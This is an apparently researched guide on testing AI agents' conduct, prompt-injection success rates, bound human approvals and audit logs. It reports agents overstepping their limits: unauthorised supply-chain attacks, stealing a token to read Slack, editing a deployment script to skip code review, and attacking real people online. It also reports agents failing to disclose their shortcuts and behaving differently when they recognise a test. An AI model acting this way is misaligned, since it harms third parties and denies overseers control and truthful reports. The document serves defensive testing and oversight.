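Whether an agent asks for permission is, by itself, a poor measure of how safely it behaves. In an AISI test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model often asked before attacking a target outside its task, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, never asked and completed far fewer attacks. Testers should therefore clearly refuse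 some of an agent's requests and leave others unanswered.

The tester also has to judge conduct from the recorded actions and the state of the systems. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model analysed attempted out-of-scope shortcuts in AISI's tests of hacking skill. When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably disclose the attempts, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. Their chain of thought, the reasoning a model produces while it works, often did not mention the shortcut. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because it searched the transcripts with a second model, which can miss cases.

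The agent passes if it causes no harm, attempts nothing unauthorized, and reaches the success rate the company set beforehand. Even after 300 independent trials with no harm or unauthorized attempts, the upper bound on the rate of such events is still about 1%, as calculated earlier for canary tests.

### How often injected instructions succeed

A prompt injection test result means little without the number of attempts and the protections in force. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a study of agent hijacking in which new attacks succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the baseline attacks. A company that tested only with the baseline attacks would have underestimated its risk about sevenfold.

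That July, CAISI attacked a finished product, ChatGPT Agent, with its protections in place. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the testers found two ordinary software vulnerabilities, which they at first thought useless to an attacker, and then combined them with an agent hijack. The combined attack worked about half the time. In certain circumstances, an attacker could have impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. A test of the model alone would have missed this, because the attack also depended on flaws in the surrounding software.

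The figures for 2026 are much lower. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document of test results and known risks published with the model, reports a test by Gray Swan, a company that specializes in attacking AI systems. The test used 1,810 selected attacks on coding, computer use and other tool use. With 15 attempts per scenario, at least one attack succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases against Astra with safeguards enabled, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The card mentions enabled safeguards only for Astra, so they may account for part of the gap.

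OpenAI's own automated attacker succeeded less often than Gray Swan's attacks. Counting each attempt separately, Astra resisted 99.79% of the automated attacker's indirect injections, up from 96.23% for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one in a set of 15 would succeed about 3% of the time. Gray Swan's higher figure comes from different attacks, and OpenAI's result probably overstates Astra's resistance because OpenAI also used its automated attacker to train Astra.

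Gray Swan collected its attacks in the first months of 2026, before Astra's release in September, so nobody had tailored them to Astra's weaknesses. The 2025 study is a reason to expect a higher success rate from attackers who tailor theirs. Even 8.5% is too high for an agent that reads strangers' email and can move money, unless something outside the model limits the loss.

### How models behave when nobody attacks them

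The same system card has unusually detailed results on mistakes and overreach. In the table, lower is better.

| Situation | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks with ambiguous instructions and similar resources | An unintended outcome, such as a payment nobody approved | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same tasks, with written rules on when to ask the user | As above | 8.0% | 3.0% |
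| A second model has just refused the action as unsafe | Retrying or evading the refusal | 5% | 0% |
| An access error or policy warning blocks the task | Looking for a way round it | 64% | 19% |
| A very hard hacking exercise with a vulnerable service next to the target | A substantial attack on that service | 55.4% | 0% |
| 54,218 past coding tasks from inside OpenAI, replayed | Conduct a reasonable user would strongly object to | 0.135% | 0.063% |

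OpenAI designed most of these tests to provoke failures, and ran the three tests of refusals, warnings and hacking without the safeguards in its products. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing the two models, but are weak evidence of how often either fails in ordinary work.

Astra improved on every measure, but written rules on when to ask barely reduced its failures, while they cut Sol's by more than half. With those rules in place, Astra still made unauthorized transactions in 4.3% of the relevant trials and disclosed data in 4.5%, even though every task could be completed safely. It took no destructive action in these trials.

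The 19% for blocked tasks is the most relevant figure for an agent with production access, because access errors are routine in production. OpenAI notes that most of these situations were low-stakes and that other controls would probably have stopped many of the workarounds. The zero in the hacking exercise is weaker evidence than it looks, as OpenAI acknowledges, because the test involved only two planted services. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for Sol on what appears to be the same test. The card's 55.4% is for the highest reasoning setting.

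In the replayed coding tasks, Astra sometimes overreached during everyday work. In one task, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages. In another, a safeguard allowed only reviewed code into production, and Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception. OpenAI attributes most such behaviour to eagerness to finish and an assumption that anything not clearly prohibited is allowed. Astra received fewer flags than Sol in total, but more for searching for credentials.

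*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on LessWrong, dismisses qualitative claims about alignment that rest on counts from routine tasks. That objection has force against the claim that Astra is "better aligned", but less against a company using such counts to estimate how often an agent oversteps in tasks like its own.

Anthropic publishes comparable tests. Failure First's *Mythos system card analysis* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model took destructive actions 0.8% of the time in one production-style test, against 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case. The figures are secondhand, but like OpenAI's, they suggest that changing the model can reduce this kind of failure severalfold.

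### The UK institute's results

To measure how well models can attack computer networks, AISI gives them hacking exercises in which they must find a hidden piece of data. In late July 2026, it ran one of these exercises 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, found that agents in 10 of those runs took 19 actions against real people and organizations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

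In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to win over the reviewer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that in several cases the outcome depended on an alert human rather than a technical barrier.

The conditions differed greatly from those of a business deployment. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking requests. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its scope. OpenAI writes that the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but nobody had told the agents to stay off the wider internet or leave real people alone. AISI had previously thought such instructions unnecessary for models with alignment training.

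The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. Sol's two actions came from one run. The remaining nine runs were Mythos 5's, or 21% of its 43. Because that figure covers only four days, and most of what it counts belonged to a single sustained line of activity, it does not give the probability that Mythos 5 will misbehave in a billing system.

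AISI then simulated the same kind of incident to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. The task was a hard hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models generated all the responses to Astra's actions, so no real system was involved, and the cyber classifiers were off. Astra completed a supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other people install) in 29.2% of runs. Help Net Security reports rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5.

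OpenAI's system card reports different numbers for AISI's test. Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Neither account explains the difference between the 12% and the 29.2%, which may come from different sets of runs. In the card's results, a clearer statement of scope reduced the attacks about thirtyfold but did not eliminate them. Every agent with a credential should therefore have such a statement.

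These results also conflict with those of OpenAI's own hacking exercise. Both tests used very hard tasks with a forbidden way out, which the same model never took in OpenAI's exercise but often took in the other test. A model that resists one planted temptation evidently may not resist a different one.

Test results for one version of a model do not carry over to the next. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to the concern that AISI's simulation had raised.

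In December, AISI published results for a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the simulated company network. It took control in every completed run, at a median cost of $168, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. The test measured ability by assigning the attack as the task, so it doesn't show whether the model stays in scope. But a more capable agent can do more damage when it goes out of scope, even if it does so no more often.

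### When the model recognises the test

A model's reasoning sometimes includes a remark that its environment looks like a test. The model may then behave differently than it would in production, much as a driver may keep to the speed limit only while the examiner's car is in sight.

The effect on the numbers is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a model recognises a fraction q of the trials and never misbehaves in those. If it misbehaves at rate b when it takes the task for real, the tester observes

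observed rate = (1 − q) × b.

If q is 50%, only half the trials provide evidence about how the agent behaves in production, so an observed rate of 1% means a real rate of 2%. After 300 clean trials, only 150 count as evidence, and the upper bound on the real rate is 2% instead of 1%.

A model could realistically recognize tests that often. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, examined Astra for OpenAI and found that it explicitly mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo had only three days, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

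In practice q is unknown, because a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. Failure First cites a figure of about 29% for this unspoken awareness in Mythos Preview. Reading the chain of thought may also become less useful. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it writes there, and less likely to include incriminating information.

Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse, since it may take risks it would avoid if it thought the consequences were real. Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in it, so its 29.2% could overstate what it would do on live systems. That is little reassurance to a company, because an agent can also mistake a real system for a simulation. In the incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude had been told it was in a simulation but was on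 the real internet. An agent in production could make the same mistake about a server with "test" in its name.

### Realistic environments and monitored trials

Building a test from real work makes it harder to recognise. For the 54,218 replayed tasks in the table, OpenAI took past conversations between its employees and coding agents, removed the last turn, and had the new model produce it again. Another model imitated the tools' responses. As a check, OpenAI showed a judge model the original and the replay side by side and asked which was real. The judge chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

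Astra still mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% of the original conversations, which came from a mix of models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had made such a remark, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, close to the 53% reduction across all tasks. These remarks therefore do not explain the improvement, though Astra might have behaved better because it recognized evaluations without saying so.

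A company can apply the same method with its own closed tickets and release requests. It should also remove obvious clues that the environment is a test, such as invented company names, empty calendars and a database in which every record has the same date. Disguising a test environment is difficult. In April 2026, AISI put an agent in a sandbox and tried to hide where it was running, but the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

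Monitored trial use removes the problem of imitation because the tasks are real. The agent can begin by proposing changes that a person carries out. This protects the data but also alters the test, because the agent never has to deal with the consequences of its own action. Later it can act directly on a small set of accounts, while a monitor checks each request and can block it. (How to widen access in stages is a matter for the grant itself.)

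The monitor has to be able to block an action before it takes effect. In July, AISI's general network monitoring raised an alarm only after agents had contacted real people, and the institute is now adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen. OpenAI expects that a monitor that sees only an agent's actions would catch most of the highly destructive ones. Subtle misconduct is harder to detect because it can look like an honest mistake.

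Trials find problems that earlier tests miss. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic gave that model a 24-hour review before wider internal use, and that the most concerning behaviours appeared only afterwards, in monitored use. The institute concludes that testing before deployment remains necessary but cannot be the main form of control. Trials can also miss rare failures. A month with 300 uneventful tasks gives the same upper bound on the failure rate as 300 clean tests, and in an ordinary month the agent may never encounter a hostile email or an access token it could misuse.

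### Certified behaviour or enforced limits

The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a response to NIST's concept paper, proposes making a behaviour test a formal condition of access. An independent auditor would certify an agent's conduct, and services would check the certificate alongside the access token. The certificate would expire, and a change to the model version, instructions, tools or safety controls could require a new assessment. The Box Commons is a trade association in formation that is developing such certificates, so it has an interest in the proposal being adopted. But its main argument is sound, since an agent can authenticate correctly, stay within its permissions and still do harm.

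The opposing view is that only limits the agent cannot override should count. AISI drew that lesson from its own incident, writing that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". The results above support this view. The same model scored 0% on one temptation and 29.2% on another, revising a sentence in the prompt changed its conduct thirtyfold, and a certificate issued for GPT-6 Astra would not have shown how GPT-6.1 would behave.

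*V and V takes on OpenAI's long horizon incidents* argues that testers can treat most failures to follow instructions or stay in scope as ordinary system failures. Testers can list the kinds of situation an agent may face, since listing every situation is impossible. They can then find the kinds with too few trials and check each repair with new random examples that were never used in training. By the essay's own account, this approach does not work against a model that deliberately tries to defeat the tests.

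Much of the disagreement depends on how narrow the permissions can be. If an agent can only add and remove web domains, enforced limits prevent nearly all serious harm, and a behaviour test mainly shows whether the agent is useful. With a refund agent, any limit that allows correct refunds also allows some wrong ones, so the company needs to know the failure rate. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 refunds a month, averaging $80, and tests suggest that 0.5% go to the wrong person. The expected loss is $400 a month, which the company can compare with the cost of having people do the work.

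The estimate from the behaviour test fails if the agent recognised the test or an attacker finds wording that always works. A cap of $2,000 a day, enforced outside the agent, still applies in both cases. The company should therefore set the cap without relying on the test results, and use the test to decide whether to give the agent the job at all.

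## What an approval covers

A daily cap limits an agent's total losses, but a single payment or deletion can be serious enough that a company wants a person to approve it first. The word "approval" covers four acts, and a company that treats them as one may blame an approver for something they could not have known.

### Four acts called approval

Suppose Acme wants an agent to delete unused storage volumes. A manager first admits the agent to production. An engineer then accepts a plan, such as deleting staging volumes that have been idle for 90 days, up to five a day. When the agent picks a volume, the engineer may authorize that one deletion. Afterwards, somebody may inspect the result and accept it.

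| Act | What the approver can know | What the approver cannot know | Responsibility it can reasonably carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting the agent to production | The test results, the credential's scope and the largest loss it allows | Which actions the agent will take | Choosing the tests and limits, and accepting the remaining risk |
| Accepting a plan or range of actions | The goal, the permitted actions and their limits | The exact targets, and what will change during the work | Setting limits that suit the task |
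| Authorizing one action | The action and its target, if the screen shows them accurately | Anything the screen leaves out, such as where a file's contents came from | Deciding sensibly on the facts shown |
| Accepting a result | What changed in the places inspected | Damage elsewhere | Inspecting properly and ordering repairs, but not preventing the harm |

An approval covers only what the person agreed to. A manager who gives an agent access to production has not agreed to the loss of any particular storage volume, and approval for one deletion does not extend to the next. Automatic reviewers also confuse these approvals. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a model that decides for the user whether to allow each of a coding agent's actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about what the user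 had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

An approver can answer for a decision only if the facts on the screen were accurate and refusing was a practical option. If the agent wrote the description and got it wrong, the fault lies mainly with whoever let the agent describe its own request. (The law may impose further duties of oversight on the company.)

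### Building a bound approval

A bound approval is valid only for one exactly specified action, by one agent, for a limited time. European payment rules already apply this idea to customers. The code that authorizes an online payment must be linked to the amount and the payee, and changing either makes the code invalid. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) uses a gateway to apply the same principle to agents. A company can extend this design by adding a policy version and looking up the target again just before the action.

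1. **The agent makes a request.** It asks the enforcing service to delete the volume called `staging-db`. It has no other way to delete a volume.

2. **The service resolves the target.** It looks up what the name points to and finds the volume's permanent identifier. It doesn't rely on the agent for this.

3. **The service writes a record.** The record contains the action, the resolved target, the parameters, the agent's identity, the policy version, a number that no other approval uses, and an expiry time.

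4. **The service computes a digest.** This is a hash of the whole record:

   h = H(action, target, parameters, agent, policy version, one-time number, expiry).

The record needs a fixed format that separates its fields. If the service just joined them, "volume 1, 23 copies" and "volume 12, 3 copies" could both become "123" and produce the same digest.

5. **The approver reads a card and signs.** Trusted code writes the card from the record. The approver's phone then signs the digest with a passkey, a private key that the phone uses only after a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. The phone does not display what it signs, so the page that shows the card must be honest.

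6. **The service checks again and acts.** When the agent returns with the approval, the service looks up the name again and rebuilds the record using the current target, parameters, agent and policy version. It recomputes the digest and verifies the signature. It also checks the expiry time and whether the one-time number is unused. It marks the number as used before it acts, so two simultaneous requests cannot both succeed. It then deletes the volume by its permanent identifier, because the name could still change.

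An approval applies only under the policy version it was given under. If Acme tightens its rules at noon, an approval from 11:50 stops working, and somebody has to decide again under the new rules. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) describes signed approval records for Claude Code and Codex that, for the same purpose, include the policy in force.

Number formats can cause errors in the fourth step. Kodathala and colleagues found that in a Microsoft toolkit with a similar design, three of five sample decimal numbers would produce a different digest in software written in another language. The mismatch blocks valid approvals but doesn't let false ones through. Storing money as whole cents avoids the mismatch.

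### When "staging" is production

Suppose Acme's production database failed last spring, and engineers moved customers to the copy on the staging volume without renaming it. The name `staging-db` now refers to `vol-7f3a`, which holds live orders, and the agent asks to delete that volume.

A digest of the words "delete staging-db" would offer no protection, because once the approver signed, the service would recompute the same digest and the deletion would go ahead. Because the service resolves the name first, the card can show that the volume serves the production database and last received data a minute ago, which gives the approver a reason to refuse. A bare identifier such as `vol-7f3a` probably would not.

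What a name points to can also change after the approval. Suppose `staging-db` points to an idle staging volume when the engineer signs, and someone redirects it six minutes later.

| Field | Engineer signs at 14:00 | Agent returns at 14:06 |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Delete volume | Delete volume |
| Resolved target | `vol-2b91`, staging | `vol-7f3a`, production |
| Parameters | Name `staging-db`; keep backups | Name `staging-db`; keep backups |
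| Agent | `cleanup-agent` | `cleanup-agent` |
| Policy version | 12 | 12 |
| One-time number | 58210 | 58210 |
| Expiry | 14:10 | 14:10 |

If the target differs from the approved one, the digest also differs and the service refuses the request. The time of the last write belongs on the card but not in the record, because otherwise each new write would change the digest and cancel the approval.

The look-up also has to follow references. If an engineer approves a release script that runs a second script, and someone then changes the second script, the approved file still has the same hash. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* addresses this by extending the approval to the files that the approved file refers to.

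A malicious web page can show a harmless recipient until the user approves, then rewrite a hidden field as the browser submits the form. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) proposes comparing the approved recipient and amount with those in the outgoing request, and aborting if they differ.

### Testing the approval

As in the earlier tests, an unaltered request must first succeed. Each of the remaining tests then breaks one condition.

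| Test | What the tester does | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Changed parameter | Gets approval for an $80 refund, then submits $81 | The service refuses and no money moves |
| Reused approval | Submits the approved refund twice in a row, twice at once, and again after restoring the harness's earlier saved state | Exactly one refund goes through |
| Expired approval | Presents the approval a minute late, with the clock on the agent's machine set back | The service refuses, and the approver has to decide again |
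| Moved target | Points `staging-db` to another volume after the approval | The service refuses and both volumes survive |
| Different agent | Has a second agent, and then a sub-agent, present the approval | The service refuses both |
| Misleading summary | Has the agent describe the deletion of production data as routine staging work | The card shows the same facts as it would with an honest summary, and approvers refuse at the rate the company set beforehand |

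Common software fails several of these tests. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten frameworks and tools for building agents and could measure binding for eight approval mechanisms. Three executed only the approved action, and a fourth failed only against someone who could write to its saved sessions. In the other four, the action could change after approval. LangGraph and Agno, for example, ran whatever parameters were in the saved state when the agent resumed.

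Five mechanisms ran an approved action twice when the tester restored an earlier state. One of them, OpenAI's Agents SDK, had passed the test for changed parameters, so a company cannot infer from a mechanism passing one test that its other checks work.

In their own trials, Kodathala and colleagues succeeded every time in changing or replaying an action after approval when the approval did not specify the action. They never succeeded in doing so against their gateway. They also used a program that checks security protocols to prove that the gateway executes only what the approver approved. The proof assumes that the approver decides from the card and ignores the agent's explanation, that only the approver can register a passkey, and that the page shows the card that belongs to the signature. Software can help enforce the second and third assumptions, but the first depends on the approver.

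Testing whether a misleading summary can win approval should involve human approvers, as well as a check that the approval card shows the actual request. Kodathala and colleagues used 15 language models as approvers. In one case, the agent was supposed to email a report to the user's boss but secretly added another recipient. All 15 models approved the email when they read the agent's description, and all 15 refused it when they read a card built from the actual request. Across 23 attacks, using the card instead of the description raised the refusal rate from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests when they read the card, mostly because the test emails contained placeholder text.

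These results do not show how people would respond. The team also simulated an approver who believes whatever the agent writes. Attacks on that approver succeeded 54% of the time, whether the agent wrote the entire card or only a box marked as untrusted. When the team removed the box, attacks succeeded 5% of the time. The 15 models did about as well without the box, so leaving it out seems safer.

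A company can test its human approvers by mixing fake harmful requests into their normal work and counting how many they refuse. If they refuse all 60 in a batch, the upper bound on their error rate is about 5%, under the same conditions as for the canary test. The fakes must be rare, because people may check more carefully when they expect harmful requests to be common.

### Carrying the details to another company

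A bank has no access to Acme's approval record, so the agent's token has to include what Acme's approver agreed to. An ordinary OAuth scope might be only "payments". *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) defines a field called `authorization_details` that can specify a transfer of €123.50 to Merchant A's account. The authorization server shows these details when it requests consent and attaches them to the token, so the bank can reject any other amount or payee. The authorization server must also reject a request that contains a field it does not recognize.

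An entry in this format can grant more than a quick reading suggests, because it permits every combination of the values it lists. A request to read and write contacts and photos permits all four combinations. An agent that only needs to read contacts and write photos has to send two entries.

The standard provides no general way to decide whether one request is for less access than another, because each service defines its own fields. Zehavi (2026) points out in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* that programs also lack a standard way to discover which fields a service expects, and proposes one.

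Rich Authorization Requests do not replace a bound approval. The example token in the standard lasts an hour, and none of the common fields limits it to a single use. Unless the bank adds that limit, an agent could pay Merchant A twice on one approval.

### A valid approval for a forbidden result

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that binding cannot catch. A user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct, the file does not change after the approval, and the digest matches, but the approver has authorized sending the rows that the user prohibited.

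To prevent this, the approver needs to know where the file's contents came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which data the agent reads and treats any file the agent later writes as derived from that data. Before each important action, the monitor classifies the action as allowed, against the user's instructions, or impossible to judge from the information available. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it also blocked actions, the rate of harmful results from one agent fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

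They then tested how to present such information to people. Each of 80 unpaid volunteers used one of four screens to judge six harmless and six harmful requests.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact parameters added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's instructions and a full log in time order added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
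| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the difference between the last two screens runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 more. With each of these screens, people approved 7 of the 30 violations that depended on a link across several steps. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests.

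### How often people say yes

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The figure in Anthropic's earlier post on the classifier was 93%. These figures alone can't show that people click without reading, though they are often taken as a sign of it.

Let d be the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of harmful requests that people refuse, and f the share of harmless requests that they refuse. Then

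approval rate = (1 − d)(1 − f) + d(1 − c).

An approval rate alone doesn't show how well a reviewer catches harmful requests. If 3% of requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 97%, but so does someone who refuses 3% at random and catches almost none of the harmful ones. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, the perfect reviewer approves 99.9%. Anthropic acknowledges that most approval prompts in Claude Code probably concern safe, routine commands.

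Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual prompts. This suggests that they read plans more closely, but they may also reject a plan just to ask for a better one. In Anthropic's settings data, a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, which is more direct evidence that users find them a burden.

An experimenter can measure attention only by using requests known to be harmful. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one prompt in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

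The testers worked in a practice environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers working on their own code. Anthropic also does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start. The company used the study to justify replacing manual prompts with its own product. Still, 13.6% is so low that these weaknesses are unlikely to fully explain it.

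In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied people without software backgrounds as they supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan compared having users approve every action, having a model pass only some actions to the user, and having participants set rules in advance.

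| Study and method | People | Harmful or excessive requests | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary prompts | 1,053 | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence stated | 20 | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Yan, model chooses what to ask | 44 | 7 of the 10 passed to the user | 53.9% |
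| Yan, rules set in advance | 35 | 7 of 18 | 39.6% |

The studies' tasks and participants differ too much for a strict comparison, but people stopped far fewer harmful requests in the study where such requests were rare, as they would be in production. So the two smaller experiments probably overstate how well approvers would do in ordinary work.

Some of the approvals in Yan's study may also have been deliberate. When every action needed approval, 88.2% of participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, a call many people would welcome. Only 20.6% let it announce their trip publicly.

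### What dialogs hide

People also approve harmful actions because the approval dialog does not show what those actions will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports involved both. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the file contains. The reports come from people who noticed damage, so they do not show how often prompts fail.

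Other dialogs let the agent or a tool control the text. Kodathala and colleagues sent a message padded with 400 blank characters through MCP's feature for asking users questions, and the padding arrived unchanged. An attacker could use padding like this to push the dangerous part of a request off the screen. The same feature produced identical dialogs for a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another. Under MCP's documentation, sensitive requests should use a different mode.

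A name can also mislead. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the merchant's identifier determines who gets paid, but the sample card shows a name that the merchant chooses, so two different payees can look the same.

*Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of 303 people, found that many were susceptible to deception that reached them through an agent. It recommends warnings that interrupt the user and checks that take little effort.

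### Consent fatigue and the replies to it

Frequent prompts encourage reflexive clicking, which NIST compares to MFA bombing, an attack in which someone with a stolen password sends login requests to the owner's phone until the owner taps "approve" to make them stop. NIST warns that reflexive approvals no longer establish who is accountable. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that one of the NIST post's authors repeated the warning at a conference in 2026, where he spoke of "consent exhaustion".

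Limiting the number of approval prompts is only a partial defense against a flood of requests. Kodathala and colleagues found no such limit in any of the seven agent tools where they could measure this. When they added limits to their own gateway, flooding a simulated approver with requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time.

#### Approve plans in advance

NIST mentions "flight plans", which a person approves before the agent starts. A plan lets the approver consider the whole task once, with time to think, but the approver must decide before knowing the exact targets. Acme's plan to delete idle staging volumes could cover the mislabelled volume unless the service checks each target against the plan.

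People may also hesitate to commit themselves in advance. In Yan's study, participants who set rules beforehand chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was about to act. They then approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions they were asked about. They blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who reviewed each action individually, with a 95% interval of 8 to 32 points. Yan added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison. The rules covered broad categories such as spending money, and a detailed plan might work better.

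Advance permission also makes the first decision more consequential. Kodathala and colleagues let simulated approvers allow similar future actions, within limits. With a fairly attentive approver, the success rate of attempts to change the recipient fell from 20% to zero, but with a careless one it rose from 30% to 70%, because a careless approval now covered later actions too.

#### Reserve prompts for rare, high-impact actions

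If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and one is harmful, a person who reviews all of them is looking for one in 1,000. If the service asks only about the 20 irreversible actions, and the harmful one is among them, the person is looking for one in 20. Anthropic's and Yan's figures give some reason to think that asking about fewer actions would help.

The company does not review anything below the threshold, so an agent can avoid review by splitting a large payment into small ones. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway therefore adds up recent actions and requires approval again after five actions or $200 within ten minutes. Fewer prompts do not guarantee better decisions. The model in Yan's study reduced the prompts from 18 to 10 and referred every excessive action to a person, but people still approved 46% of those actions. The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, which is probably too short to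 measure fatigue.

#### Use automatic policy for the rest

Fixed rules or a classifier can decide routine cases. Microsoft describes a specification in which a policy can allow, warn about, deny or escalate an action. A classifier handles more cases than fixed rules do, but its mistakes are harder to predict.

Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, far more than the testers did. An earlier version blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of real cases in which an agent had gone too far. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. With automatic policy, nobody looks at most actions before they happen, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

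#### Require two people for irreversible acts

A service can require two approvers to sign the same digest before it acts. If their mistakes were independent, two people using Hossain and colleagues' best screen would both approve about 6% of harmful requests, compared with 24% for one person. They would also both approve fewer harmless requests, about 74% compared with 86%. At the refusal rate in Anthropic's study, two people would still let through about 75% of dangerous commands.

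In practice, the two approvers' mistakes are not independent, because both read the same card and each may rely on the other to check it. Requiring two signatures also slows the company down, and there may be nobody to sign at night. For deletions, a delay like the one Railway introduced can be better than waiting for a second signature.

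## Audit records that show tampering

When a customer disputes a refund, Acme has to establish what its agent requested, who approved it and what the payment service did. Acme can rely on the log for this only if nobody has changed it. An engineer, an intruder or even the agent may be able to alter it, and whoever caused the loss has a reason to do so.

A tamper-evident record is a log that lets people detect later changes, even if nobody can prevent them. Cryptography makes changes to existing entries easy to detect, but it can't reveal actions that nobody recorded, so those need a different remedy.

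### What to record

An entry for Dana's $80 refund could contain these fields.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time and numbers | 10:02:14 UTC; entry 58,211; request number `r-3307` |
| Agent and software version | `refund-agent`, copy 3; versions of the harness, model and tool list |
| Person or system it acted for | Dana, through the support agent |
| Request | Refund $80 on order 4417 to the original card |
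| Policy decision | Allowed under policy version 12 |
| Approval | Approval 7714, signed with Dana's passkey |
| Credential identifier | `cred-0932`, never the key or token itself |
| Result | $80 refunded, with the payment service's reference |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses a similar list but separates the request the model proposed from what ran. The two can differ, for example when the harness adds parameters. The log should also include refused requests, because they show that a control worked and that the agent tried something it should not have.

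An audit entry that leaves out the details of a request may be almost useless. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that a September IETF draft on agent identity lists seven minimum fields for an audit record, but these don't include details such as an email's recipient. An entry with only those fields could show that the agent had permission to send an email without showing who received it.

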